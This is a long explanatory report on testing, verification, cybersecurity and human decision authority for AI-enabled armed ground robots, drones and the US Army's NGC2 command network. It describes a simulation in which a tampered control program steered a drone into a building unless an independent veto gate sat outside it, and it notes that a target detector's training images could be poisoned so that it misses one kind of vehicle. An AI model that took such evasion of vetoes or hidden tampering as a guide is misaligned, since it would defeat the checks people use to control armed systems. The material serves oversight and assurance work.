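*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which checks whether AI-enabled and autonomous systems work in realistic use. It requires testers to combine live systems with simulation so that they can safely explore failures and degraded states. For a ground robot, these could include dust on the lens, a lost satellite signal or a damaged wheel.

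Testers need to report failure rates separately for conditions such as clear weather and dust. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of trials in clear weather and 20% in dust. If 90% of the trials take place in clear weather and the rest in dust, the overall failure rate is 2.9%, but a unit working in dust would see the robot fail one time in five.

The manual also requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from the developers. This set can't share any examples with the training data, and it should include new situations and faulty inputs. If developers had access to the test data, they could adjust a model until it did well on the test without getting any better in the field. After fielding, testers must evaluate changes in performance caused by model updates or by drift, a mismatch that gradually develops between the model and its operating conditions. They must also support ways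 to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual doesn't yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The plan is to add both when test procedures mature. The manual therefore excludes, for now, a driving program trained by reinforcement learning and a language model like the one that reportedly ranked targets in Maven.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warns that technical test scores may not correlate directly with performance in the field. It wants safety rules for tests to reflect the different risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew. This is a good reason to let uncrewed vehicles take more risks on a driving course, but it applies much less to tests of their guns.

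### A simulated robot team

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital twin to test the rules that link detection, approval and action. The twin simulates two drones and one UGV defending a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. The simulated vehicles run real autopilot software.

The software sent one drone to intercept and the UGV to observe only after several checks. Radar and radio detections had to agree within three seconds, and then a camera had to confirm the object. The confirmed threat and a supervisor's approval had to be valid at the same time. On each vehicle, a separate safety program could veto dangerous movements.

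The main experiments covered 11 configurations with 20 valid runs each, or 220 in total. In three of the configurations, the system received conflicting evidence, a late camera confirmation or a refusal from the supervisor. It launched no missions in those 60 runs.

That result is encouraging, but the researchers calculate that 20 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 16%. The 3/n rule gives a similar 15%. Combining all 60 runs would give a lower but misleading figure, because each group of 20 tested a different check.

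Another experiment compared two places to put the veto, using a tampered control program that steered a drone towards a building. When the veto depended on that program obeying it, the drone hit the building in all ten runs. With an independent gate between the control program and the autopilot, the drone stopped about six metres short in all ten. Ten runs without a collision are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 28%, but the difference between the two results is strong evidence that the location of the veto matters. This supports keeping fire control outside the software it is supposed to restrain.

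The simulation also exposed faults that nobody had planned to test for. In an early version, the software kept issuing new missions for the same intruder, which sent both drones after it, and the drones collided. The safety program didn't detect the danger because the drones' sensors faced only forward. The researchers fixed the software so that it assigned each target only once.

Timing caused problems here too, as it had in the Patriot. When the researchers froze the safety program's clock, the program never detected that its sensors had stopped sending data and kept using their last readings. The system acted when the supervisor took up to ten seconds to approve, but never when approval took 20 seconds, because the confirmed threat had expired by then.

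The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They used one scenario on one computer, and a script played the supervisor. The simulator generated detections from the intruder's true position, so the study tested how the system combined reports, not whether a detector could recognise anything. The safety program ran on the same computer as everything else, although the design calls for separate hardware. The study also offers limited evidence about ground robots, because the collision tests used drones and the UGV's mission was only to observe.

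### Proving small parts correct

Formal verification can cover every case instead of a sample. Engineers write a rule in mathematical form and use software to prove that a program always obeys it. A rule for a gun might be that the fire signal never turns on without a valid, unexpired order. If the program has 16 internal states and eight yes-or-no inputs, a computer can check all 4,096 combinations in moments.

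DARPA tried this on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. They used seL4, an operating system core with a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Hackers working for the programme started with access to a less critical part of the helicopter's computer but could not break into the flight controls.

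Engineers reserve proof for small parts because it takes so much work. The first proved version of seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, proving a driving system of two million lines would take more than 4,000 person-years.

Recent work aims to make proof more practical and extend it to groups of machines. PROVERS, a newer DARPA programme, is developing tools for software engineers who aren't experts in proof. Borghoff and colleagues cite a 2025 framework for landing several drones, which combines automated checking of a mathematical model with running software so that two drones never get the same landing pad. Their own runs show only that their coordination rules worked in the conditions they tested, so they leave any general guarantee to a separate formal analysis.

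The 2025 Department of Defense guidebook recommends formal verification, but warns that it needs scarce experts, struggles with very large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. A proof is also only as useful as the specification the code is proved to meet. A proof that the Patriot's clock software followed its design would not have helped unless someone had specified how many hours the clock had to stay accurate.

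### Why learned perception resists proof

Even writing the rule for a target detector is hard. A person understands "report an armoured vehicle only when there is one", but nobody has a mathematical definition of every image that contains an armoured vehicle, including those with mud, shadows and netting.

Checking every image is impossible too. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10 to the power of 24,000 possible versions. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to one particular image won't change its label. Such a proof helps against some kinds of interference, but it doesn't show that the original label was right.

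Engineers also cannot easily tell what a detector has learned. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red, because its software has learned the colour of a stop sign but not its shape. The software could pass every test with ordinary signs and still stop the vehicle for a red barn.

Small changes to an image can also have large effects. There is typically no formal theory to guarantee how a modern model will behave, according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations. The proposal recommends extensive tests across many scenarios, including deliberate attempts to fool the model.

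Engineers can still prove properties of the software around the detector. For example, they could prove that a detection alone can never cause a shot, whatever its label. That would prevent a false detection from causing a shot by itself, but it would not protect people from an operator who believes a wrong label and approves the attack.

### Assurance cases

Since each kind of evidence covers only part of the problem, engineers can combine them in an assurance case. Kapusta and colleagues define this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. For an armed robot, the main claim might be that its gun never fires without a valid order. The case could divide it into four smaller claims:

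| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Only the fire-control computer can send the fire signal | Wiring inspection and tests of the isolation |
| Its program rejects every invalid order | Formal proof |
| The robot is running the approved version | Comparison of software fingerprints |
| A stray electrical signal cannot fire the gun | Hardware tests, including damaged cables |

The last claim answers a possible objection to the first three. Assurance specialists call such an objection a defeater, and looking for defeaters is probably the most valuable part of the exercise. A team that collects only favourable test results can produce hundreds of pages of evidence and still overlook a basic failure such as a broken cable.

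An assurance case also makes changes easier to assess. If engineers rewrite the program that checks orders, they must redo the proof, but the wiring inspection may still be valid. Kapusta and colleagues want teams to repeat their checks periodically and after important events, because a system's performance can change after it enters service.

The main weaknesses are that large cases take a lot of work to maintain and that, as the guidebook acknowledges, it is hard to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. If the four claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. The official who accepts the risk needs to know which claim is weakest, and for a robot that nominates targets it will usually be the claim about recognising them.

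## How are the software and data protected against intrusion?

Armies protect a kill chain by limiting what each person and program can reach, checking software before and during use, and cutting off anything that behaves suspiciously. In September 2025, a US Army security official found that an early version of NGC2, the Army's new command network, lacked some basic protections.

An intruder could harm the secrecy, accuracy or availability of the information in the chain.

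| Harm | Example | When soldiers would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The enemy reads where robots are watching and which targets staff have nominated | Perhaps never, because everything still works |
| Accuracy | The intruder changes a target's position or label | Possibly only after a strike |
| Availability | Screens go blank or reports stop arriving | Usually at once |

Loss of accuracy is the most dangerous of these for people near a target. A crew will usually stop if a screen goes blank, but a false coordinate in the right format looks like any other. An intruder who changed a coordinate could therefore misdirect a strike without touching the weapon. At Minab, a wrong database entry was enough to send missiles to a school, although that error came from neglect rather than an intrusion.

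### Why a shared data layer spreads the damage

Older US command systems tended to keep their data separate, so someone who broke into the supply program could learn about fuel deliveries but needed another way into the artillery program. A common data layer removes much of that separation.

Suppose an army runs 40 applications, and each has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder in. The chance that at least one lets an intruder in during a year is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), whether or not the applications share data. However, if they share a data layer with no internal barriers, the intruder may get the data of all 40 applications instead of just one.

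Fortune (2016) reported that the Pentagon's test office had found persistent security weaknesses in WIN-T Increment 2, an Army battlefield network that preceded NGC2. The office warned of a risk to the entire defence network because so many systems were interconnected.

Separate systems have weaknesses too. Each one needs its own patches, and staff make mistakes when they retype data from one into another. With a shared layer, defenders can watch for intruders in one place and fix a common flaw once. Sharing is probably still the better choice, but only with strong barriers inside the layer.

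### Captured robots and contested radio links

Unlike a headquarters computer, which soldiers guard, a ground robot may sit alone for days beyond the front line. If it breaks down there, enemy troops can take it with its computer, storage and radio intact. They might recover maps, recent images, a copy of the target detector and the credentials that let the robot join the network.

There is little public evidence on what armies have learned from captured ground robots. The closest is in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to the report, teams tested physical security nine times in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. At several military facilities, they found weaknesses that made later access to computer networks possible. Unlike a robot in a field, those facilities had guards and locked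 doors.

Designers can limit the damage from losing a robot by storing little data on it, encrypting that data and deleting it early. They can also give each robot its own credentials, so that headquarters can cancel those of a lost robot without changing the others. If 100 robots shared one secret key, losing one would mean replacing the key on the other 99, including those on missions.

Headquarters can cancel a captured robot's credentials, but someone first has to realise that the enemy has the robot. A robot that stops reporting may have been captured, or a hill may be blocking its signal. Headquarters could cut off a working robot by cancelling its credentials too soon, or accept false reports by waiting too long. One compromise is to keep receiving the robot's reports but bar anyone from nominating a target based on them alone.

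Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading a radio message, and authentication lets the receiver check that the message came from a particular robot and that nobody has altered it. Neither prevents jamming, and an encrypted transmission can still reveal roughly where the robot is. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, NGC2 can use private 5G, satellites and ground-based links, so a unit can stay connected if it loses one of them.

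DOT&E also issued a report in February 2025 on demonstrated risks to military platforms and command systems through civil and tactical data links. The office's annual report, however, has no findings on the links that ground robots use.

### The NGC2 memo of September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, was the authorising official for the NGC2 prototype, responsible for judging whether its security risks were acceptable. On 5 September 2025 he signed a memo stating that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carries Reuters' account of the memo, reports that he wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary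 could gain "persistent undetectable access".

Any authorised user of the system could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did, so someone could have misused classified information without leaving a record.

The third complaint was that applications from outside companies were running on the platform without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others, still under review, each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment.

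These counts are hard to interpret because code scanners often flag flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. But the Army did not yet know which findings mattered. If an analyst needed half an hour to review each one, the 600 or more findings in those three applications would take at least 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

The weaknesses also made each other worse. An intruder could get in through a flaw in one application and then use the open access to read everything else, and the lack of a log would hide the intrusion.

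Chiulli blamed the security deficiencies on haste as well as on the code. He wrote of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril had boasted that it had a prototype running in a field test eight weeks after it won the contract.

#### The replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That doesn't contradict Chiulli, whose vulnerability counts were for other companies' applications. The statement also doesn't address whether users of the combined system could see too much.

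Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, did not dispute the findings. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports him as saying that the Army's streamlined process had helped the programme office and the vendor sort the vulnerabilities quickly and put mitigations in place. dev.ua reported that this allowed the NGC2 experiment Ivy Sting to go ahead without delay on 15 September, ten days after the memo.

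The repairs probably took longer than "immediately" suggests. According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a brief summary of press coverage, Garciga said that most problems took days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work. In mid-October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still described finer access control and data labelling as goals, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

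The Army has not published a list of fixes or the results of a retest. Engineers may well have closed the worst gaps quickly, since adding user roles and turning on logging are standard work. But the new logs can't show whether anyone misused the system before logging began.

Congress wanted more evidence too. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the draft defence bill would withhold half of NGC2's development money until there was proof that the system worked.

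### Fort Irwin, July 2026

Project Convergence-Capstone 6, the Fort Irwin exercise that served as NGC2's main trial, lasted ten days and involved about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Axios reported from the exercise that NGC2 by then combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*).

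Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo. But the procedures they described address his complaint about unchecked applications. Every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and security teams keep scanning it during use. The Army has turned away vendors that couldn't meet its requirements. Army Cyber Command also assessed the system's defences alongside the trials and passed its findings to the developers.

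Scans mostly find known kinds of flaw, so the Army also monitors how applications behave. An officer of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. He didn't say what they found, so it could have been a false alarm, but the episode is good evidence that the quarantine mechanism works.

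Some soldiers at Fort Irwin temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connectivity, not an attack or a quarantine. Others kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets.

The exercise also exposed a conflict between security and ease of use. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once, with further checks in the background. This is sensible because people find ways around a login they can't manage under fire. But it makes the background checks more important, because an enemy could pick up a tablet that is already logged in.

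### Limiting what users and programs can reach

The most direct answer to the memo is to give each user or program only the access its job requires, a rule called least access. A robot operator might see that robot's images and send detections, while a gun crew sees approved fire orders. The company that maintains a map application might update the map without seeing any target records.

Role-based access gives everyone in the same job the same rights. Attribute-based access, which Rey wants, also depends on details such as the user's clearance and the data's label. It is more precise, but it only works if the data are labelled, and SAPIENT's detection reports have no dedicated field for labels.

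Strict access rules can cause trouble in combat. If a gun crew's leader is wounded, the replacement may need access within seconds. A common solution is emergency access that expires quickly and alerts a supervisor.

Least access is part of zero trust, an approach that checks every request on the assumption that intruders are already inside the network. DOT&E concluded from its fiscal 2022 assessments that even partial use of zero trust could help units keep operating through a cyberattack if they had experienced defenders. The Pentagon's deadline for adopting it is 2027. In September 2026, GAO found that six of 18 major defence IT programmes had no plan to adopt it, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs*. Those are business systems, so the finding doesn't show how far NGC2 has adopted zero trust.

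Digital signatures let a robot reject software that was altered in transit, but the robot will still accept a malicious package if an intruder controls the signing key or tampered with the code before it was signed. An intruder can also compromise a target detector before signing by tampering with its training images. The signing key therefore needs at least as much protection as the robots, and reviewers need to know where both the code and the training data came from.

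Isolation limits the damage when the other defences fail. If each application runs in its own compartment and can exchange only certain messages, a compromised weather program can't rewrite a target's position. Fire control needs the strongest barrier, for the same reason engineers separate it from the driving software.

### What independent testers have found

A vendor's own security team may miss a flaw because it shares the designers' assumptions. A programme office under pressure to deliver has reasons to treat a flaw as minor, while independent testers have less at stake. Red teams try to break in as an enemy would. In purple teaming, they work openly with the defenders so that weaknesses can be fixed almost as soon as they are found.

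DOT&E, which reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, judged the survivability of 12 systems of all kinds in fiscal 2025. It rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) passed. The improvement could easily be chance, because the 2025 figure covers only 12 systems.

Testing the parts separately doesn't show whether they are secure when connected. In 2024 the Army tested the cyber defences of a new air-defence launcher and its missile magazine, but not of the whole platoon with its radar and command software. DOT&E therefore could not determine whether the connected system would survive a cyberattack. The same problem arises when a robot, a data layer and a gun from three companies are connected.

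The command-post software that preceded NGC2 was tested against simulated attackers. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* found that it could survive cyberattacks when trained Army cyber defenders supported it, so a unit without those defenders shouldn't expect the same result.

NGC2 has no comparable public verdict. It has no entry in DOT&E's 2025 report, and it was not among the 173 systems on the office's oversight list on 30 September 2025. Department of War rules require cyber testing during development even for prototypes, so NGC2's prototype status would not explain a complete lack of testing. The program's size doesn't explain the missing entry either. The office's criteria include high cost and strong congressional interest, and the Army put NGC2's costs through fiscal 2026 at about $3.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns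 information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*.

DOT&E can do this kind of work. In the same year, it published six cyber assessments of the Joint Fires Network, a priority system for US forces in the Pacific. Army Cyber Command's assessments of NGC2 may be just as thorough, but outsiders can't see the results.

An independent assessment is becoming more urgent because the network is growing. III Armored Corps was already receiving a baseline version in September 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

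Methods for testing the AI itself are less mature. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E's cyber assessors were still developing ways to evaluate AI systems under attack, and held three working groups with the services, universities and companies to review available methods and tools. An ordinary security test can show whether an intruder could replace a detector's weights, but it is much harder to test whether someone has manipulated the detector to miss one kind of vehicle, since it may perform normally on everything else.

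### When quarantine removes a tool that soldiers need

Automatic quarantine is fast, but a false alarm can take away a working tool during a fight. Suppose the monitoring software wrongly flags an application once in every 1,000 hours of use. Forty applications running continuously through a ten-day exercise would total 9,600 hours of use and have about ten false quarantines. If investigators need two hours to clear each one, soldiers would be without some tool for about 20 of the 240 hours.

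A less sensitive monitor would cause fewer interruptions, but it would give a real intruder more time. Making it very sensitive could also help an enemy who only wants to disrupt the unit.

Whether to quarantine a suspect program depends on what it does. A unit can manage without a supply tracker for two hours, so quarantining the tracker at the first sign of trouble does little harm. Quarantine also makes sense for a program that merges target reports, because a false position could kill the wrong people and soldiers can usually fall back on slower methods. The decision is hardest for a counter-drone program, because a commander already under drone attack may reasonably prefer a suspect program to none. The Army should settle such cases in advance and name who can override a quarantine, because nobody will have time to debate it during an attack.

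Partial quarantine can reduce the trade-off. The software could stop a suspect application from sending or changing anything while soldiers continue to see its last picture, clearly marked as old. Staff would need to check any target records the application had already changed, as they would after a rollback.

During a full quarantine, units need a backup that doesn't depend on the same software, such as voice radio and a map on a whiteboard. Soldiers who are used to tablets will probably stop keeping whiteboards unless commanders make them practise without the network.

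## Which decisions are reserved for people?

People make at least nine kinds of decision in a kill chain with ground robots, several of them before a robot leaves its base. American and British policy both require a human role in the use of force, but neither requires a person to approve each attack. International law does not explicitly require this either. How closely a person controls a particular strike therefore depends on the weapon, the mission and the commander's orders.

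### The human decisions along the chain

| Decision | When | Who usually decides | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the weapon is lawful | Before the force adopts it | Government lawyers and officials | Test results |
| Rules of engagement | Before and during the operation | Senior commanders, within political limits | Very little |
| Permitted target types | Before the mission | Commander, with intelligence and legal advice | Rejects other types |
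| Area and time limits | Before the mission | Commander | Maps, and enforcement of the limits |
| Confirmation of identity | After a detection | Operator or analyst | An image, a label and a score |
| Expected civilian harm | Before the attack, and again if the scene changes | Commander who orders the attack | Estimates of blast and of people nearby |
| Order to attack | Before the weapon fires | Holder of engagement authority | A proposed target and weapon |
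| Abort | Until the weapon can no longer be stopped | Operator or commander | Warnings of a change |
| Assessment | After the attack | Analysts and commander | New images |

Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. They can be stricter than the law but not looser. They often depend on ideas such as hostile intent, which a detector can't measure, so commanders must translate them into object types, boundaries and times. This translation loses some of the meaning. For example, a detector might be able to recognize an "armed person", but that label covers police officers and farmers guarding livestock as well as enemy soldiers.

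Engagement authority, the right to order an attack, belongs to a named person, who may be able to delegate it with conditions. A company commander might be allowed to attack an armoured vehicle in an open field but have to ask brigade headquarters about the same vehicle beside a house. The robot's operator may have no such authority. An operator approved the simulated attack at Fort Knox, but in a real unit might first have to ask a commander. Software that accepts an approval should therefore check who gave it and whether that person's authority covers this type of target in this place.

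Confirming identity takes more than a correct label. A detector may correctly label a person as an enemy soldier but miss that the soldier is badly wounded or surrendering, and the law forbids attacking a soldier in either condition.

The time available to abort an attack depends on the weapon. An operator has 100 seconds to call off a loitering munition that flies five kilometres at 50 metres per second, if the radio link holds, but no time to call off a machine gun once it has fired. A second strike on the same target needs a new decision, because people may have come to help the wounded.

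### How one decision can govern many machine actions

Suppose a commander permits a robot to search an area of two by three kilometres from 06:00 to 10:00 the next day, and to nominate any armoured vehicle it finds as a target. These limits define the robot's permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. The robot may drive, detect, track and nominate, but it may not fire. If its software examines ten frames a second, the commander's one decision covers 144,000 examinations over the four hours. Nobody approves each examination, which is acceptable because a person must still approve any attack.

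If the commander also lets the robot attack, the same decision covers every shot the next morning. The commander knows what kind of object the robot will fire at, but not which objects, or exactly when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes this uncertainty as a consequence of activating any weapon that picks its own targets.

Mistakes in an advance decision can repeat. An operator who approves attacks one at a time might mistake an excavator for a tank once. If the commander has permitted attacks on "tracked vehicles", the robot may fire at every excavator in the area.

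An advance decision also goes out of date. Suppose the commander permits attacks because the area is empty, but civilians enter it at random about once every ten hours. The chance that somebody enters is about 10% during a one-hour permission (1 − e^−0.1) and about 70% during a 12-hour one (1 − e^−1.2). Shorter permissions, smaller areas and a cap on the number of attacks all keep the robot's actions closer to what the commander intended. However, someone then has to renew the permission often, over a link that may not work.

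### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to autonomous weapons. Much of it appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Britain has joined but the United States has not. The US accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

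**Distinction** means that soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the protocol, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The protocol doesn't define doubt as a percentage, and a detector's score alone can't establish that someone isn't a civilian, since most alerts can be false where targets are rare.

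**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how far fragments will fly and perhaps how many people are in a house. Judging the military advantage is much harder for software because it depends on the commander's plan. For example, a vehicle that carries a bridge matters far more the day before a river crossing than a week after. There is also no agreed formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives.

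**Precautions** reduce the risk of breaking the other two rules. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Robots can help with precautions because an uncrewed vehicle can wait and watch for longer than a soldier under fire, and no crew die if it is destroyed. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these laws, warns that it is difficult to predict and limit what autonomous weapons will do. A commander who can't predict a weapon's effects has little basis for judging whether the harm will be proportionate.

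A central dispute is how much activity counts as one attack. If each shot is an attack, somebody has to make these judgements for each shot, or at least closely foresee each one. If a four-hour mission with 20 shots is one attack, a commander could in principle make the judgements once, before the mission starts, although this becomes harder to defend as missions get longer and cover a wider area. The treaty doesn't settle what counts as one attack, because its drafters were not thinking of robots.

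#### Why the duties fall on people and states

The protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A robot can't hold a legal duty. It doesn't understand an order as lawful or unlawful, and no court can punish it. States are responsible for what their armed forces do, whatever equipment they use. Commanders and operators can also be criminally liable for war crimes, although prosecutors must generally prove knowledge or intent.

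The US military's manual on the law of war also says that rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. This view doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. The commander must be able to use the weapon lawfully, but the weapon need not make legal judgements. Most states in the UN talks accept that responsibility stays with humans, but they disagree about how much control a person needs to bear it.

#### Weapons review

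Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. For an armed ground robot, lawyers need to know what it can detect, how often it is wrong and where the force intends to use it. Using the robot might be lawful against tanks in a desert but not against people in a town.

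Software updates make this review harder to keep current. Repeating it in full for every retrained detector would be impractical, so states need criteria for a new review, such as a new type of target or a large change in error rates.

The US is also speeding up some reviews. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The deadline is reasonable if the test results are ready, but lawyers who need further tests will be under pressure to do without them. The memo doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone weapons in operations. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected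 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

### The American rules

#### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued the current public edition of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. The design of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

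The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the previous edition, and the 2023 edition kept the same approach. The word "appropriate" allows for differences between weapons. A gun defending a ship has seconds to stop a missile, while planners may have days to study a building. This flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to show that anyone has broken the rule.

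The directive's main safeguard is review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. They consider matters such as testing, legal compliance and whether operators can understand and control the system.

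Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from the requirement of human judgement:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, provided they select objects and not people.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way.

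A ground robot that waits for a person to approve each target, as at Fort Knox, would probably count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. If the Army removed the approval step and let the robot choose its own targets on the attack, the robot would need senior review. The counter-drone turret on the mine-clearing truck at Fort Bragg could probably be exempt from review even if it fired without approval, as long as a person supervised it.

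In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised edition appears to be public, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI while keeping commanders accountable and systems controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a weapon could meet that definition without anyone approving its attacks in advance.

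The definitions may change too. Amid disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. A narrower definition would remove some weapons from the senior review even if their software stayed the same.

#### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces attack. It didn't release the document, which isn't classified, but Bloomberg News reviewed and described it in a report that NDTV republished.

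A new chapter on the future describes a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". This forecast of what US forces may need shows officers and suppliers what to prepare for, but it doesn't permit any robot to fire.

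The doctrine is more cautious elsewhere. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix rejects automation as a replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever tools they use. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions, but doesn't provide any.

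When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the statement describes present practice and the doctrine a possible future. But the statement isn't a rule, and it doesn't define "critical". It may also leave out older automatic defences such as the Phalanx, a naval gun that can find and shoot down missiles by itself, because its software isn't usually called AI.

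The Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidance on AI. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials from three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and carry less force than a directive. The office that helps teams apply them had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

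#### The defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase comes from Senator Mark Kelly, whose amendment the committee adopted, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

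The draft is more specific than the directive about design. It would require that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something fails. The system would have to record how it selected targets and give its controllers enough data to monitor it. The draft would also write the existing senior reviews into law and require DOT&E to test systems against realistic opponents. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so it might struggle to do the extra work.

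The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The only decision it reserves for people in all circumstances is whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other lethal force, it bans the use of AI or autonomy "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Congress would be putting a vague phrase from the directive into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observed that the text doesn't spell out what such judgment would look like.

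A separate bipartisan bill goes further. For five years, it would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A robot's detection would then need confirmation from a source such as a soldier's own observation. The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons. Because the bill lists these as alternatives, human supervision alone might be enough. Missile defence would be exempt.

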